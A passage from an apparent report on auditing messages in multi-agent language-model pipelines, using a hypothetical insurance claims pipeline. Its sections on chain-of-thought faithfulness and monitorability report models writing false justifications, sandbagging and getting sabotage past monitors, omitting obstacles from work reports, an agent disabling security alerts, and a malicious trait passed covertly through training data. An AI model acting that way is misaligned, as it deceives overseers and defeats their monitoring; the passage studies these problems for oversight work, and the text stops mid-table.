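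None of these comparisons tests typed messages against free text. Both tools add summaries and a new layout, and DiLLS also adds filters and labels. AgentStepper's breakpoints, which let a developer pause a live run, probably made no difference because the participants worked with recorded runs. The underlying messages also mixed the two forms already. In the framework behind Magentic-One, agents exchange typed objects that carry text, and coding agents' logs contain a lot of JSON.

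A direct test would use runs with known faults and write every message as both a record and a paragraph containing the same facts, as Sigdel and Baral did with their tool descriptions. One group of people would read the records and another the paragraphs, with the same layout and the same amount of time. The test would measure the share of faults each group found.

### Intermediate steps that people can edit

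Readable steps have helped people in other ways. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) used LaMDA, a Google language model roughly comparable to GPT-3. They split a writing task into a chain of small steps, each with its own prompt, and let people read and edit what passed from one step to the next. The chain turned blunt criticism of a presentation into friendly advice. The first step listed the problems ("too much text"), the second suggested remedies for each, and the third combined everything into a paragraph. In the comparison condition, people had the same model and a single text box.

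Twenty people from a large software company, none of them machine-learning specialists, each did one of two tasks with both interfaces. On a seven-point scale, they gave the chain 6.2 for control and the text box 4.5. For help in thinking through the task, the scores were 6.0 and 3.6. They also rated the chain significantly more transparent. Two judges who didn't know which interface had produced which result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time.

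The steps also changed how people dealt with errors. With the text box, they often reran the same prompt in the hope of a better answer, but with the chain they could find the step where a problem began and correct the text there. For example, people making French flashcards for a trip to Paris removed irrelevant topics, such as education, before the next step turned the remaining topics into sentences. Participants in the AGDebugger study also valued being able to change a message and see the effect.

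This is evidence for readable intermediate text, but it comes from a favourable case. The chains had three steps, most of the messages were short lists, and the users were present throughout and knew what result they wanted. An auditor who opens the file on claim C-2041 months later may have short messages to read, but none of the other advantages. The transparency score was a rating of how open the system seemed, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether people could correctly explain a result. Even with three steps, four participants were unsure how a change in one place would affect the final text, and nine found the chains more complex and harder to learn than the text box.

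The study also compared a chain with a single prompt, so the benefit may have come from dividing the task, regardless of the form the intermediate messages took. Format came up only during design. An early version used a table with a column for each kind of information, and two users complained that editing cells felt unnatural, as if they were no longer talking to the model. The final version used ordinary text fields with labels such as "Short suggestions for improvement". Two complaints are weak evidence, but the solution is interesting because it kept the fields and changed only their appearance.

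### Whether people can read formal rules

A record with English labels is fairly easy to read, but the rules behind it are harder to understand. A person needs to understand those rules to know what a pipeline could do, beyond what it did on one occasion.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how much people learn from reading signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how quantities change over time. In one of their examples, taken from earlier research, G_[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Replacing G with F would require z to be below 1.69 at least once in that period. Researchers often call such specifications interpretable because each symbol has an exact meaning. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

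In their experiment, 62 people judged specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into any red players, who stood still. Each participant saw 30 cases out of a possible 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification, and the participant had to choose one of three answers:

- the specification is valid, because blue wins under every plan that satisfies it;
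- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because at least one plan satisfies it and still lets blue lose.

The specification appeared as a formula, as English text with indented lines, or as a decision tree. Each participant first practised with all three formats and earned more money the more questions they answered correctly.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People familiar with formal methods tended to do better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred the English text, and some stressed how much it helped to have the symbols spelled out, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The study could have missed a modest benefit, but with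 scores this low, translating the symbols clearly didn't make people reliable at judging whether a specification was valid.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan. The task required them to consider every plan that the rules allowed, and writing the rules in English doesn't shorten that search.

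Practice may not help much either. In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgements with active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, and it did not differ significantly between people who had no active learning, people who had it, and people who had it with feedback on their answers.

The claims pipeline has a similar problem. The rule "no payment before a check" allows two identical payment orders after a single check, in which case the insurer would pay the policyholder twice. The rule is in plain English and sounds safe, but a reader who pictures the normal sequence of one check and one payment will find that it works and may not think of the sequence with two payments.

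These experiments are more relevant to schemas and other rules than to individual messages. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier study in which people decided whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, but they had training in logic or experience with such formulas, and they chose between only two answers. It is probably easier to compare a single case with a rule than to foresee everything the rule allows. If so, a staff member could reliably confirm that the €6,800 payment on claim C-2107 is within the insured sum and still misjudge whether the pipeline's rules prevent double payments.

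### Order and missing context

Long runs are hard to read because of the order of the messages as well as their number. Sheng and colleagues interviewed eight developers before building DiLLS, and all eight said that understanding a run as a whole took a lot of mental effort. Some took notes and reconstructed the system's plan from them. Related messages could be far apart, and the developers had to connect them by hand. One developer, using medical scan analysis as an example, warned against looking at any agent's behaviour in isolation, because a later action may make up for an earlier failure.

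Suppose the extractor first records the date of loss in claim C-2041 as 3 May, the checker flags a mismatch with the plumber's invoice, and the extractor corrects the date to 3 March before the assessor decides again. An auditor who comes across the first message will find a real error that didn't affect the payment. If they read only the last few messages, they won't learn that the pipeline made the error. To find out what the insurer paid for and why, they have to know which message replaced which. DiLLS made this kind of work easier. Its advantage over the log was clearest for bad plans and skipped steps, which a reader can detect only by comparing messages from different parts of the run.

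The messages don't contain everything a reader needs. One of the developers often had to infer whether the agents had done what they planned, because the log didn't record it. A reader may also not know what the receiving component can do. In the second part of the AGDebugger study, eight people got a list of the errors earlier participants had found and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer by editing messages. Only two succeeded. Of the 24 edits they made, 14 added more specific instructions.

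Some of these edits failed because the web agent could carry out only one action per instruction, a limit that nobody could have learned from the text. Participants asked it to do several things at once, such as visiting three websites before it replied. Epperson and colleagues point out that conventional programming interfaces often make such limits explicit through types and input checks. A schema for the web agent's instructions, with room for one action and one address, would have shown participants what the agent could do and made the pipeline easier for a program to check.

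Readers can miss context in the claims pipeline too. Suppose the software gives the assessor only the first 20 pages of each policy, and the exclusion for slow leaks is on page 23. The assessor writes that the policy covers burst pipes and that it found no exclusion that applies. The message is clear, and it is true of the pages the assessor received. An auditor could read every message about claim C-2041 and still not discover why the exclusion played no part in the decision. If the software listed the pages the assessor had received alongside each of its messages, the auditor could see the reason, whether the message was a record or a paragraph.

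## Whether the text a person reads is what the system acts on

An auditor who understands every message about claim C-2041 knows what the components wrote. To infer from the messages why the insurer paid, the auditor must also assume that each component stated what it relied on and that the next one acted on the meaning a person would take from the text. If both assumptions hold, the messages are faithful. Clear writing guarantees neither, since a clear sentence can give the wrong reason.

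### Messages and chains of thought

Most research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a single model writes out before it answers. A model can do part of its reasoning in the internal calculations behind each token without writing down the results, so its chain of thought may omit the step that determined the answer.

A message between separate components is different, because the assessor has no access to the extractor's internal calculations. Drexler's point about absent information applies here. If the extractor's paragraph is all the assessor receives about the claim, anything the assessor uses from the policyholder's letter must have come through that paragraph. The auditor therefore knows that whatever led the assessor to pay came from the paragraph, the policy wording, or something the model had learned or made up.

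The guarantee covers only what the receiver could have used from the sender. It doesn't show which sentence the assessor acted on, or whether the extractor took the date of loss from the letter, as it reported, or from a photograph. The order of the facts in the paragraph could also convey something that a reader overlooks, such as the extractor's doubts about the claim.

In many pipelines, components also get information from outside the messages. Suppose the extractor saves notes about customers in a shared memory, and one note records two earlier water claims. If the pipeline's software adds that note to the assessor's prompt, an auditor who reads only the messages won't know that it affected the assessment. The same problem arises if the assessor opens the plumber's invoice in a shared folder. A trace should show that lookup if the assessor used a tool, but it may not show text that software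 inserted into a prompt.

Components that run on the same base model also share habits acquired in training. The extractor might tend to write "reports" instead of "says" when a story seems doubtful, and the assessor might respond to the difference even though nobody planned it. Shared habits can also weaken the checker. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A checker built on the assessor's model could therefore accept a bad reason because it would have given the same one.

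### Stated reasons and real ones

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. As Exame recounts, they gave two models test questions with hints about the answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints.

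A paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which Exame also describes, found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed to name the hint counted as faithful by other measures. The 25% and 39% figures therefore probably underestimate how often the reasoning was faithful, but they still show that a reader can't count on finding every influence in the text.

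Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable to the extent that a person or another model can use it to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), described this kind of monitoring as a promising but imperfect safety tool that might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading the chain of thought can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) gave some reassurance, because it is hard for a model to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its chain of thought if it can't control what it writes in it.

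By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and notes that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations.

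Later reports mostly reach similar conclusions. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. It bases this on how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they do write, both of which it calls imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia's summary of the research adds that in some tests, models with more control over what they write were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI's summary of its GPT-6.2 models, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from the institute's own testing that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

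The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training to shorten it, and monitorability improved in all three.

Showing a monitor the reasoning can make it miss more violations. Exame reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference, and in other published tests the extra text helped. Plausible reasons in the chain of thought may have led the monitor to pass actions it would otherwise have flagged.

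These results matter for pipelines because some messages contain reasons, and a reason in a message is no more guaranteed to be accurate than one in a chain of thought. When the assessor writes to the checker that the policy covers sudden bursts, it is describing its own decision after the fact. Reports of completed work have the same weakness. OpenAI acknowledges, in a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An auditor can therefore rely on a message more as a record of what the receiving component could have known than as an explanation of what the sender did.

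### How often receivers misread a message

Even an accurate message can fail if the receiver interprets it differently than the sender intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent also applied the instruction to monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A person reading the instruction would have expected the agent to stay out of the chat, and probably would not have thought of the alerts.

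Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, tried to measure how often models misread messages they receive. They took 6,629 questions from six collections of factual questions, put each into the same simple template, and sent it to five openly available models of moderate size. Each model then had to identify the task the message had set by choosing from three options: a description of the intended task, a description of a similar but different one, or "none of these". For a question that asked for a particular person or thing, the wrong description asked for the category it belonged to. They repeated the test six times for each message and model, changing the wording and order of the options.

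Overall, the models failed to choose the intended task 4.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron, but much of that gap came from where the test placed the intended task among the options. Nemotron was wrong 24.5% of the time when the intended task was last, and less than 5% of the time when it was first or second. With only the first two positions counted, the rates ranged from 1.45% for Qwen3.6 to 5.50% for Mistral Small 3.2, still nearly a fourfold difference between models reading identical text.

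It is less certain that these errors were misreadings. When the models only had to answer the question, in a separate run, their answers passed in 32% of the cases counted as misreadings. Yang and colleagues infer that checking answers alone would miss many misreadings, but a model that answers correctly may well have understood the question and only picked the wrong description of it. On five of the six collections, the failure rate when models had chosen the intended task was within five percentage points of the rate when they had not. If choosing the wrong description usually meant working on the wrong task, the gap should have been much larger.

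The messages were also short benchmark questions, so the 4.4% figure is weak evidence about an assessor that reads a paragraph about corrosion. A low rate could still matter in a pipeline, because the risk recurs at every hand-off. If each claim takes 12 messages, and the receiver has an independent 2% chance of misreading each one, about 22% of claims (1 − 0.98¹²) will involve at least one misreading. Some misreadings would be harmless, and the checker might catch others.

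On a separate set of 1,579 questions, Yang and colleagues had a model revise each message to remove features that had predicted errors. The failure rate fell from 4.16% to 2.31%, while a general request for clarity reduced it only to 3.85%. Of the guided revisions, 97% kept the original question and added a line about the expected answer, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." The guided revisions helped all five models, so they hardly needed to be tailored to the model receiving the message. A schema for the reply could have supplied the same information by requiring a person's name.

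### Editing a message and rerunning the receiver

Researchers can test directly what a receiver acts on by changing the message and checking whether the outcome changes as the text implies. Lanham and colleagues did this with chains of thought in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then let the model finish its answer. How strongly the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely by task.

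The approach suits a pipeline because the message is already a separate object that a developer can edit. Suppose the paragraph about claim C-2041 had one more sentence: "She says that a member of staff told her on the phone that the policy would cover this." The assessor has the whole policy, including the exclusion for slow leaks. The assessor writes to the checker that the insurer should pay €4,200 because the policy covers sudden bursts and the corrosion doesn't prove an earlier leak. An auditor could test that explanation as follows.

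1. Save everything the assessor received, including its instructions, the policy, any notes from shared memory and the model's settings.
2. Rerun the assessor 20 times on the original message. The same input can lead to different decisions, so a single rerun proves little.
3. Change one fact that the stated reason depends on, and write down beforehand how the decision should change. Here the auditor replaces the mention of corrosion with a statement by the plumber that the joint had leaked for weeks.
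4. Change something that the stated reason gives no role. The auditor removes the sentence about the phone call.
5. Reword the whole paragraph without changing any facts, which shows whether the assessor reacts to particular phrases.
6. Run each new version 20 times and compare the decisions with the predictions.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Message to the assessor | Payments expected from the stated reason | Payments in 20 runs |
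|---|---|---|
| Original | most | 18 |
| Joint had leaked for weeks | few | 16 |
| No mention of the phone call | as many as before | 7 |
| Same facts, new wording | as many as before | 17 |

The assessor paid almost as often when the invoice described a long leak, which the policy excludes. It paid far less often without the sentence about the phone call. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as wide as 18 against 7 has a probability below 0.001 if that sentence makes no difference. So the reason the assessor gave the checker was not the main one. The sentence about the phone call was in plain English, but nobody could have told from reading the messages that it had decided the claim.

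This test covers only what the receiver acts on. To find out whether a sender's message states what the sender relied on, the auditor has to change the sender's inputs. For example, if the auditor removes the plumber's invoice from the file and the extractor still mentions corrosion, it didn't get that fact from the invoice.

An edit that leaves the decision unchanged is harder to interpret than one that changes it. If the auditor deletes the sentence about corrosion and the decision stays the same, the assessor may have ignored the sentence, or it may have read about the corrosion in the invoice in a shared folder, which the auditor would also have to change. Two facts may also each be enough for the decision, so removing only one has no effect. An edit can also leave an odd gap or contradiction in the message, and the assessor may then behave in a way it never does with real claims.

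The method also works for typed messages. A program can change "burst_pipe" to "slow_leak" in thousands of records and rerun the assessor on each. Editing paragraphs takes a person or another model, and someone must check that each paraphrase kept the meaning. Lin's experiment with swapped definitions applied the same kind of test to a schema instead of a message. Repeated runs cost money with either kind of message, so an insurer would probably test only a sample of claims and any that a customer disputes.

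### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

When one model learns from another's output, it can pick up a trait that neither a filter nor a human reader catches. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. A program kept only answers in the right format, with at most ten whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers then trained another copy of the original model on 10,000 of these answers. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

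A harmful trait passed on in the same way when the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Although the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, the students gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably detect the traits in the data.

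The effect depended on training, and usually on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not have this effect on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. Models also didn't pick up the trait when they only read the examples in their prompts. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, a small training step that imitates any output of a teacher can't move a student away from that teacher if both started from the same weights. Imitating the numbers changes some of the same internal settings that produce the preference, so the numbers don't need to contain a decodable message about owls.

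In the claims pipeline, the extractor can't pass a trait to the assessor in this way while both models stay fixed. It could do so if the insurer used the extractor's old messages to train a new assessor built on the same base model as the extractor. A schema would offer little protection, because the numbers in the experiment had already passed a strict format check. Building the new assessor on a different base model would help more, although it could still learn from ordinary mistakes in the messages.

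Models could also deliberately hide signals in ordinary-looking text, although OpenAI reports seeing no evidence of this in Astra's chain of thought.

### The pull away from ordinary language

Messages in today's pipelines mostly resemble ordinary language because the models learned from human writing. Developers who optimize a pipeline for other goals can unintentionally make its messages less like ordinary language.

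One reason is the computation involved. *Beyond tokens* points out that the sender has to generate a message token by token, and the receiver then has to process all of it. Both steps take more computation as the message gets longer and the number of rounds increases, so a developer has an incentive to remove anything that doesn't improve the result. The extractor's paragraph might shrink to "C-2041 burst 3/3, 4.2k, inv: corr. jt". A claims handler could still work that out, but more slowly, and an outside auditor might need a list of abbreviations.

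There is also a tradeoff between efficiency and readability in a single model's reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) covers Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more work before writing a token, which can reduce its need for written steps. The experts quoted in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps.

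Joint training can do more damage, because it can change what words mean. Suppose the insurer trains the extractor and the assessor together and rewards them only when the payment is correct. This reward does not favour the ordinary meanings of words. If the extractor happens to write "kitchen" more often in doubtful cases, the assessor can learn to treat the word as a warning, and further training will strengthen the habit. A person could still read the message but would misunderstand it. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, describe earlier research in which agents developed their own signals when this kind of training optimized them to complete a task, not to communicate with people.

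A developer can test for such private meanings by replacing the assessor with a model that had no part in the training. If the new model is just as capable but does much worse with the same messages, the original pair may have been relying on something other than plain English. Paraphrasing the messages is another test, since a good paraphrase should keep the ordinary meaning and disrupt a private one.

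The most radical proposal is to stop using words between components. A model represents text internally as vectors of numbers, and a sender could pass some of these directly to the receiver. *Beyond tokens* reviews 18 methods of doing this. Some send the vectors for individual tokens, taken from the input or a later layer. Others send the sender's whole cache, which stores the results of processing all the text so far, so the receiver can continue as though it had processed that text itself.

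The case for vectors is that writing a token discards information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each occupies 131,072 bits. The vector may represent the alternatives to the chosen token and their probabilities, which the token itself doesn't preserve. But this comparison overstates the vector's advantage, because its size doesn't measure how much useful information it holds, and *Beyond tokens* concedes that a message of many tokens can convey more than one token can. The extractor can also express doubt in words, as it did when it wrote that the pipe "may have been leaking for some time".

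Zhou and colleagues give a more theoretical version of the argument. Let h be the sender's internal state and f(h) the message it writes. Many different states lead to the same message, so the receiver can't recover h from f(h), and its estimate ĥ will differ from h. If the receiver then writes a message based on ĥ, it passes this error to the next component, and the errors can build up over many exchanges.

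The mathematics is sound, but it counts every difference between ĥ and h as a loss. The assessor needs only the facts that bear on the claim, not a copy of the extractor's internal state, and two states that lead to the same decision are equally good. Some losses are desirable. If the insurer wants the policyholder's name and address removed, the extractor can leave them out of a paragraph or record, but a cache of everything it read would very likely include them. The paper offers no experiment of its own to show that real pipelines fail for the reason it gives.

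According to *Beyond tokens*, vectors still tend to work better when two components work closely together, no user needs to see the message, speed is essential, and the models share an internal format or can learn to translate between formats. The paper warns against ranking the published results, because the studies use different models, hardware and definitions of delay. It also acknowledges that vectors are a poor fit for debugging, audits and safety reviews, where people need to read the messages.

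The survey describes the field as settling on a mixture, with vectors for intermediate messages and natural language for final answers and justifications. An auditor could then read only the less reliable part of the record. The intermediate messages limit what each component could have known, whereas a model can leave what decided the case out of its final justification. If the claims pipeline worked this way, the file on C-2041 would contain the assessor's remark about sudden bursts in plain language, but the phone call would be encoded in a vector.

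## Answering questions about thousands of messages

Editing a message and rerunning the assessor can show why the insurer paid one claim. Other questions are about the whole archive, such as how many slow leaks the insurer paid for last year, or whether a new model refuses more claims than the old one. The pipeline produces 3,600 messages a day, so a program has to do most of the reading. According to the argument for structure, a program can do this only if it has a known set of possible messages with fixed meanings, and only schemas provide one.

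### What typed records make possible

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many storm-damaged roofs the insurer paid for last year and what they cost. If the messages are typed, a short database query can count the records and add up the amounts, giving the same answer every time. If they are free text, a word search would also return messages saying that the storm did not damage the roof.

The count from typed records is exact for what the components wrote, but valid records often contain wrong values, as Singh and colleagues found. To learn how far the count is from the actual number of damaged roofs, the auditor has to compare a sample of records with the policyholders' letters and photographs. If 12 of 200 sampled records have the wrong damage type, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10%.

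Typed records also make it easy to compare two versions of a component. The insurer can run the old assessor and its proposed replacement on 2,000 saved claims, and a program can list every claim on which their decisions differ. The list might contain 60 claims, including 50 that the old assessor paid and the new one refused. Models vary from run to run, so the insurer should also run the old assessor twice and count how often its decisions differ. With free text, a program would have to work out the decision in each paragraph before it could make either comparison.

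Comparisons over time are less reliable. If someone edits the description of "burst_pipe", the number of recorded bursts may jump even if no more pipes are bursting. Schemas supply a known set of messages but, as Lin's experiments suggest, they don't guarantee fixed meanings. If every message included the schema and model versions, the auditor could at least see when a meaning might have shifted.

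Separate fields also allow rules about who may see what. If the policyholder's name has its own field, the software can pass it to the payer, which needs it for the transfer, and delete it from the assessor's copy. The name is harder to remove from a paragraph, where it could be anywhere, perhaps misspelled or inside an email address. But the rule applies only to the name field, so the assessor could still see the name if it also appears in a free-text notes field.

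### Proving that something cannot happen

A query shows what a pipeline has done. With typed messages, a program can sometimes also prove what the pipeline will never do.

People can easily overlook the double payment that the rule "no payment before a check" allows, but a program can search for such gaps systematically. For each claim, it tracks whether there is a valid pass from the checker and whether the insurer has paid never, once, or more than once, which gives six possible states. The program starts with no pass and no payment, then applies every message the rules permit to every state it reaches, until it finds no new states. If it never reaches a state with more than one payment, no sequence of permitted messages, however long, can lead to a double payment.

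| A payment order is valid if | Can two payments occur? | Shortest sequence that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| the claim has a pass | yes | pass, pay, pay |
| the claim has a pass, and each payment uses up the pass | yes | pass, pay, pass, pay |
| the claim has a pass, and the insurer has sent no payment for it | no | none |

The second rule still allows a second payment if the checker passes the same claim again after the first payment. Under the third rule, a second payment can't happen.

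The proof holds only if the software enforces the rule on every order. It also covers only claim numbers, so a policyholder who files the same loss under two numbers could still receive two payments. The checking grows quickly with the number of facts, since 20 yes-or-no facts give more than a million states.

The first premise is correct for this kind of question, because the program has to know every message that could change the state and what each one does. But only the passes and payment orders need to be typed. The extractor and the assessor could write to each other in free text without affecting the proof, as long as the payer acts only on typed orders.

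### A typed record in practice

*VST*, short for Verifiable Structured Transport, describes a working system built around such records. The system searches for signals that predict share prices. Two "miner" agents propose ideas, six evaluators assess the results, and a report agent sends advice back to the miners. These cycles are slow, so another model forecasts the advice the miners would get over the next few cycles. The miners try out the forecast in a separate workspace. If the results pass a series of checks, the software keeps them and skips ahead; otherwise, it returns to the earlier state. The evaluators must never see the forecast, because it could influence their judgement.

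Every message in the system is a record with three layers:

1. The envelope identifies the message, its sender and its single receiver. It also links the message to the state it came from, names the schema for its content, and specifies who may see it.
2. The body holds the original content, either as text or as a set of fields.
3. The provenance block points to the source file and to the sender's log. It also marks whether the message belongs to the real run or to a forecast, and whether the software kept the result.

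Software rejects any forecast addressed to an evaluator before storing it, but a miner that has read a forecast could still repeat parts of it in output that the evaluators see.

*VST* compares two long runs to find out whether typed records also improve the forecasts. The forecasting model received the same information about the system's state in both runs, as typed records in one and as free text in the other.

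| Measure | Typed records | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,646 | 1,100 |
| Forecasts that passed the common checks | 97.54% | 97.49% |
| Average number of cycles per accepted forecast | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Model calls per round | 10.89 | 10.80 |

The two runs' forecasts did equally well, but a small difference could have gone unnoticed, because with the 1,341 forecasts that the typed run tried, chance alone could shift the pass rate by almost a percentage point. The free-text run's signals were, if anything, better. Among the 100 best from each run over the first 1,100 rounds, the median Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) on data that neither run had used was 0.86 with free text and 0.27 with typed records. There was only one run of each kind, so this gap could be luck, and *VST* treats the comparison only as a lack of evidence that typing improves accuracy.

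*VST* claims that software can check typed records against a schema, replay them, and keep forecasts away from the evaluators. It describes this as "auditability by construction, not an empirically stress-tested guarantee". The logs from the typed run don't provide such a test either. The software rejected 33 forecasts, 6 because the evaluators saw too much risk and 27 because the measured results were poor. It rejected none for a faulty format or a forbidden receiver, so the barrier around the evaluators had nothing to block. *VST* suggests testing the barrier by deliberately sending a forecast to an evaluator and seeing whether the software blocks it.

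In *VST*, replay means rebuilding a past run from the logged text and states, without running the agents again. An auditor of the claims pipeline could use it to see exactly what the assessor had received before it decided to pay C-2041, but not whether it would decide the same way today. The log is append-only (the software adds entries and never edits old ones), but *VST* doesn't claim that the log would reveal tampering.

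Most of these gains don't depend on typed content. The report agent's advice to the miners is a plain string inside a typed record, and the rule that protects the evaluators relies on labels outside the body. The free-text run lacked the route check because its text came without an addressed envelope, but a developer can put free text in one. The insurer could do this with the extractor's paragraph:

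```
{
  "envelope": {
    "message_id": "M-88310",
    "follows": "M-88309",
    "sender": "extractor",
    "receiver": "assessor",
    "visible_to": ["assessor", "checker"]
  },
  "body": "The policyholder says that a pipe under her kitchen sink burst on 3 March ...",
  "provenance": {
    "source_log": "extractor-0309",
    "status": "committed"
  }
}
```

A program could check this message's route, and an auditor could put it in order with the others, without a schema for the paragraph. Counting storm-damaged roofs would still require either a field for the damage or a person or language model to read the paragraphs.

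### A model as the reader

Language models can now do that reading, which is the best reply to the argument for structured messages. A model that searches the paragraphs for signs of earlier leaks doesn't need a list of possible messages, and the insurer can later ask it a different question about the same archive. But the model makes mistakes, and when faults are rare, even a good model raises mostly false alarms.

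Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages, a little under three days' output, are faulty. A model reads them all and catches 90% of the faulty messages, but also flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If p is the share of faulty messages, s the share of them that the model catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

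ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%.

Five out of six alerts are false, but a person reading 250 words a minute could get through the 585 flagged messages in about three hours, compared with 53 hours for all 10,000. A second model could recheck the alerts first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, about 81 true and 25 false alerts would remain. Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, however, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

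A validator makes no such errors when checking its own rule. If 30 of the 100 faulty messages order a payment above the insured sum, a validator with that rule catches all 30 and raises no false alarms. It misses the other 70 because the rule doesn't cover their faults. The insurer can run the validator first and then the model, which would catch about 63 of the remaining 70, for a total of about 93.

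Sometimes the auditor needs only the number of faulty messages and not a list of them. If a is the share that the model flags, the estimated share of faulty messages is

(a − f) / (s − f) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 1%.

This works well only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate precisely. An auditor who thought the rate was 4% when it was really 5% would estimate that 2.2% of messages were faulty, more than twice the true share. Measuring a 5% rate to within half a percentage point would require checking about 7,300 sound messages by hand. It would be less work to check all 585 alerts and a random 1,000 of the other messages. Those 1,000 would contain about one missed fault, which would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 50 among all the unflagged messages. The auditor could then say that the 10,000 messages contain between 90 and roughly 140 faults.

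This refutes the first premise as a general claim. Analysis requires a known error rate, but that rate doesn't have to be zero, and people can measure a program's error rate on free text by checking enough of its answers. The premise still holds for proofs and, in practice, for questions about very rare faults, where false alarms far outnumber real faults.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The auditor can easily check many of the model's answers. For example, a person can read a paragraph and see whether it mentions corrosion. Judging which message caused a bad outcome is much harder, and researchers have tested models on this in detail.

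*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of logs of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts identified the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error. An error is decisive if the failed run would have succeeded with that one mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, the experts label the earliest.

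Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the error: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The results below are for GPT-4o when it wasn't given the correct answer to the task. An algorithm built some of the systems by assembling a team of agents for each task, and the hand-built system was Magentic-One.

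| Method | Right agent (generated, hand-built) | Right step (generated, hand-built) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1%, 12.0% | 19.1%, 4.2% |
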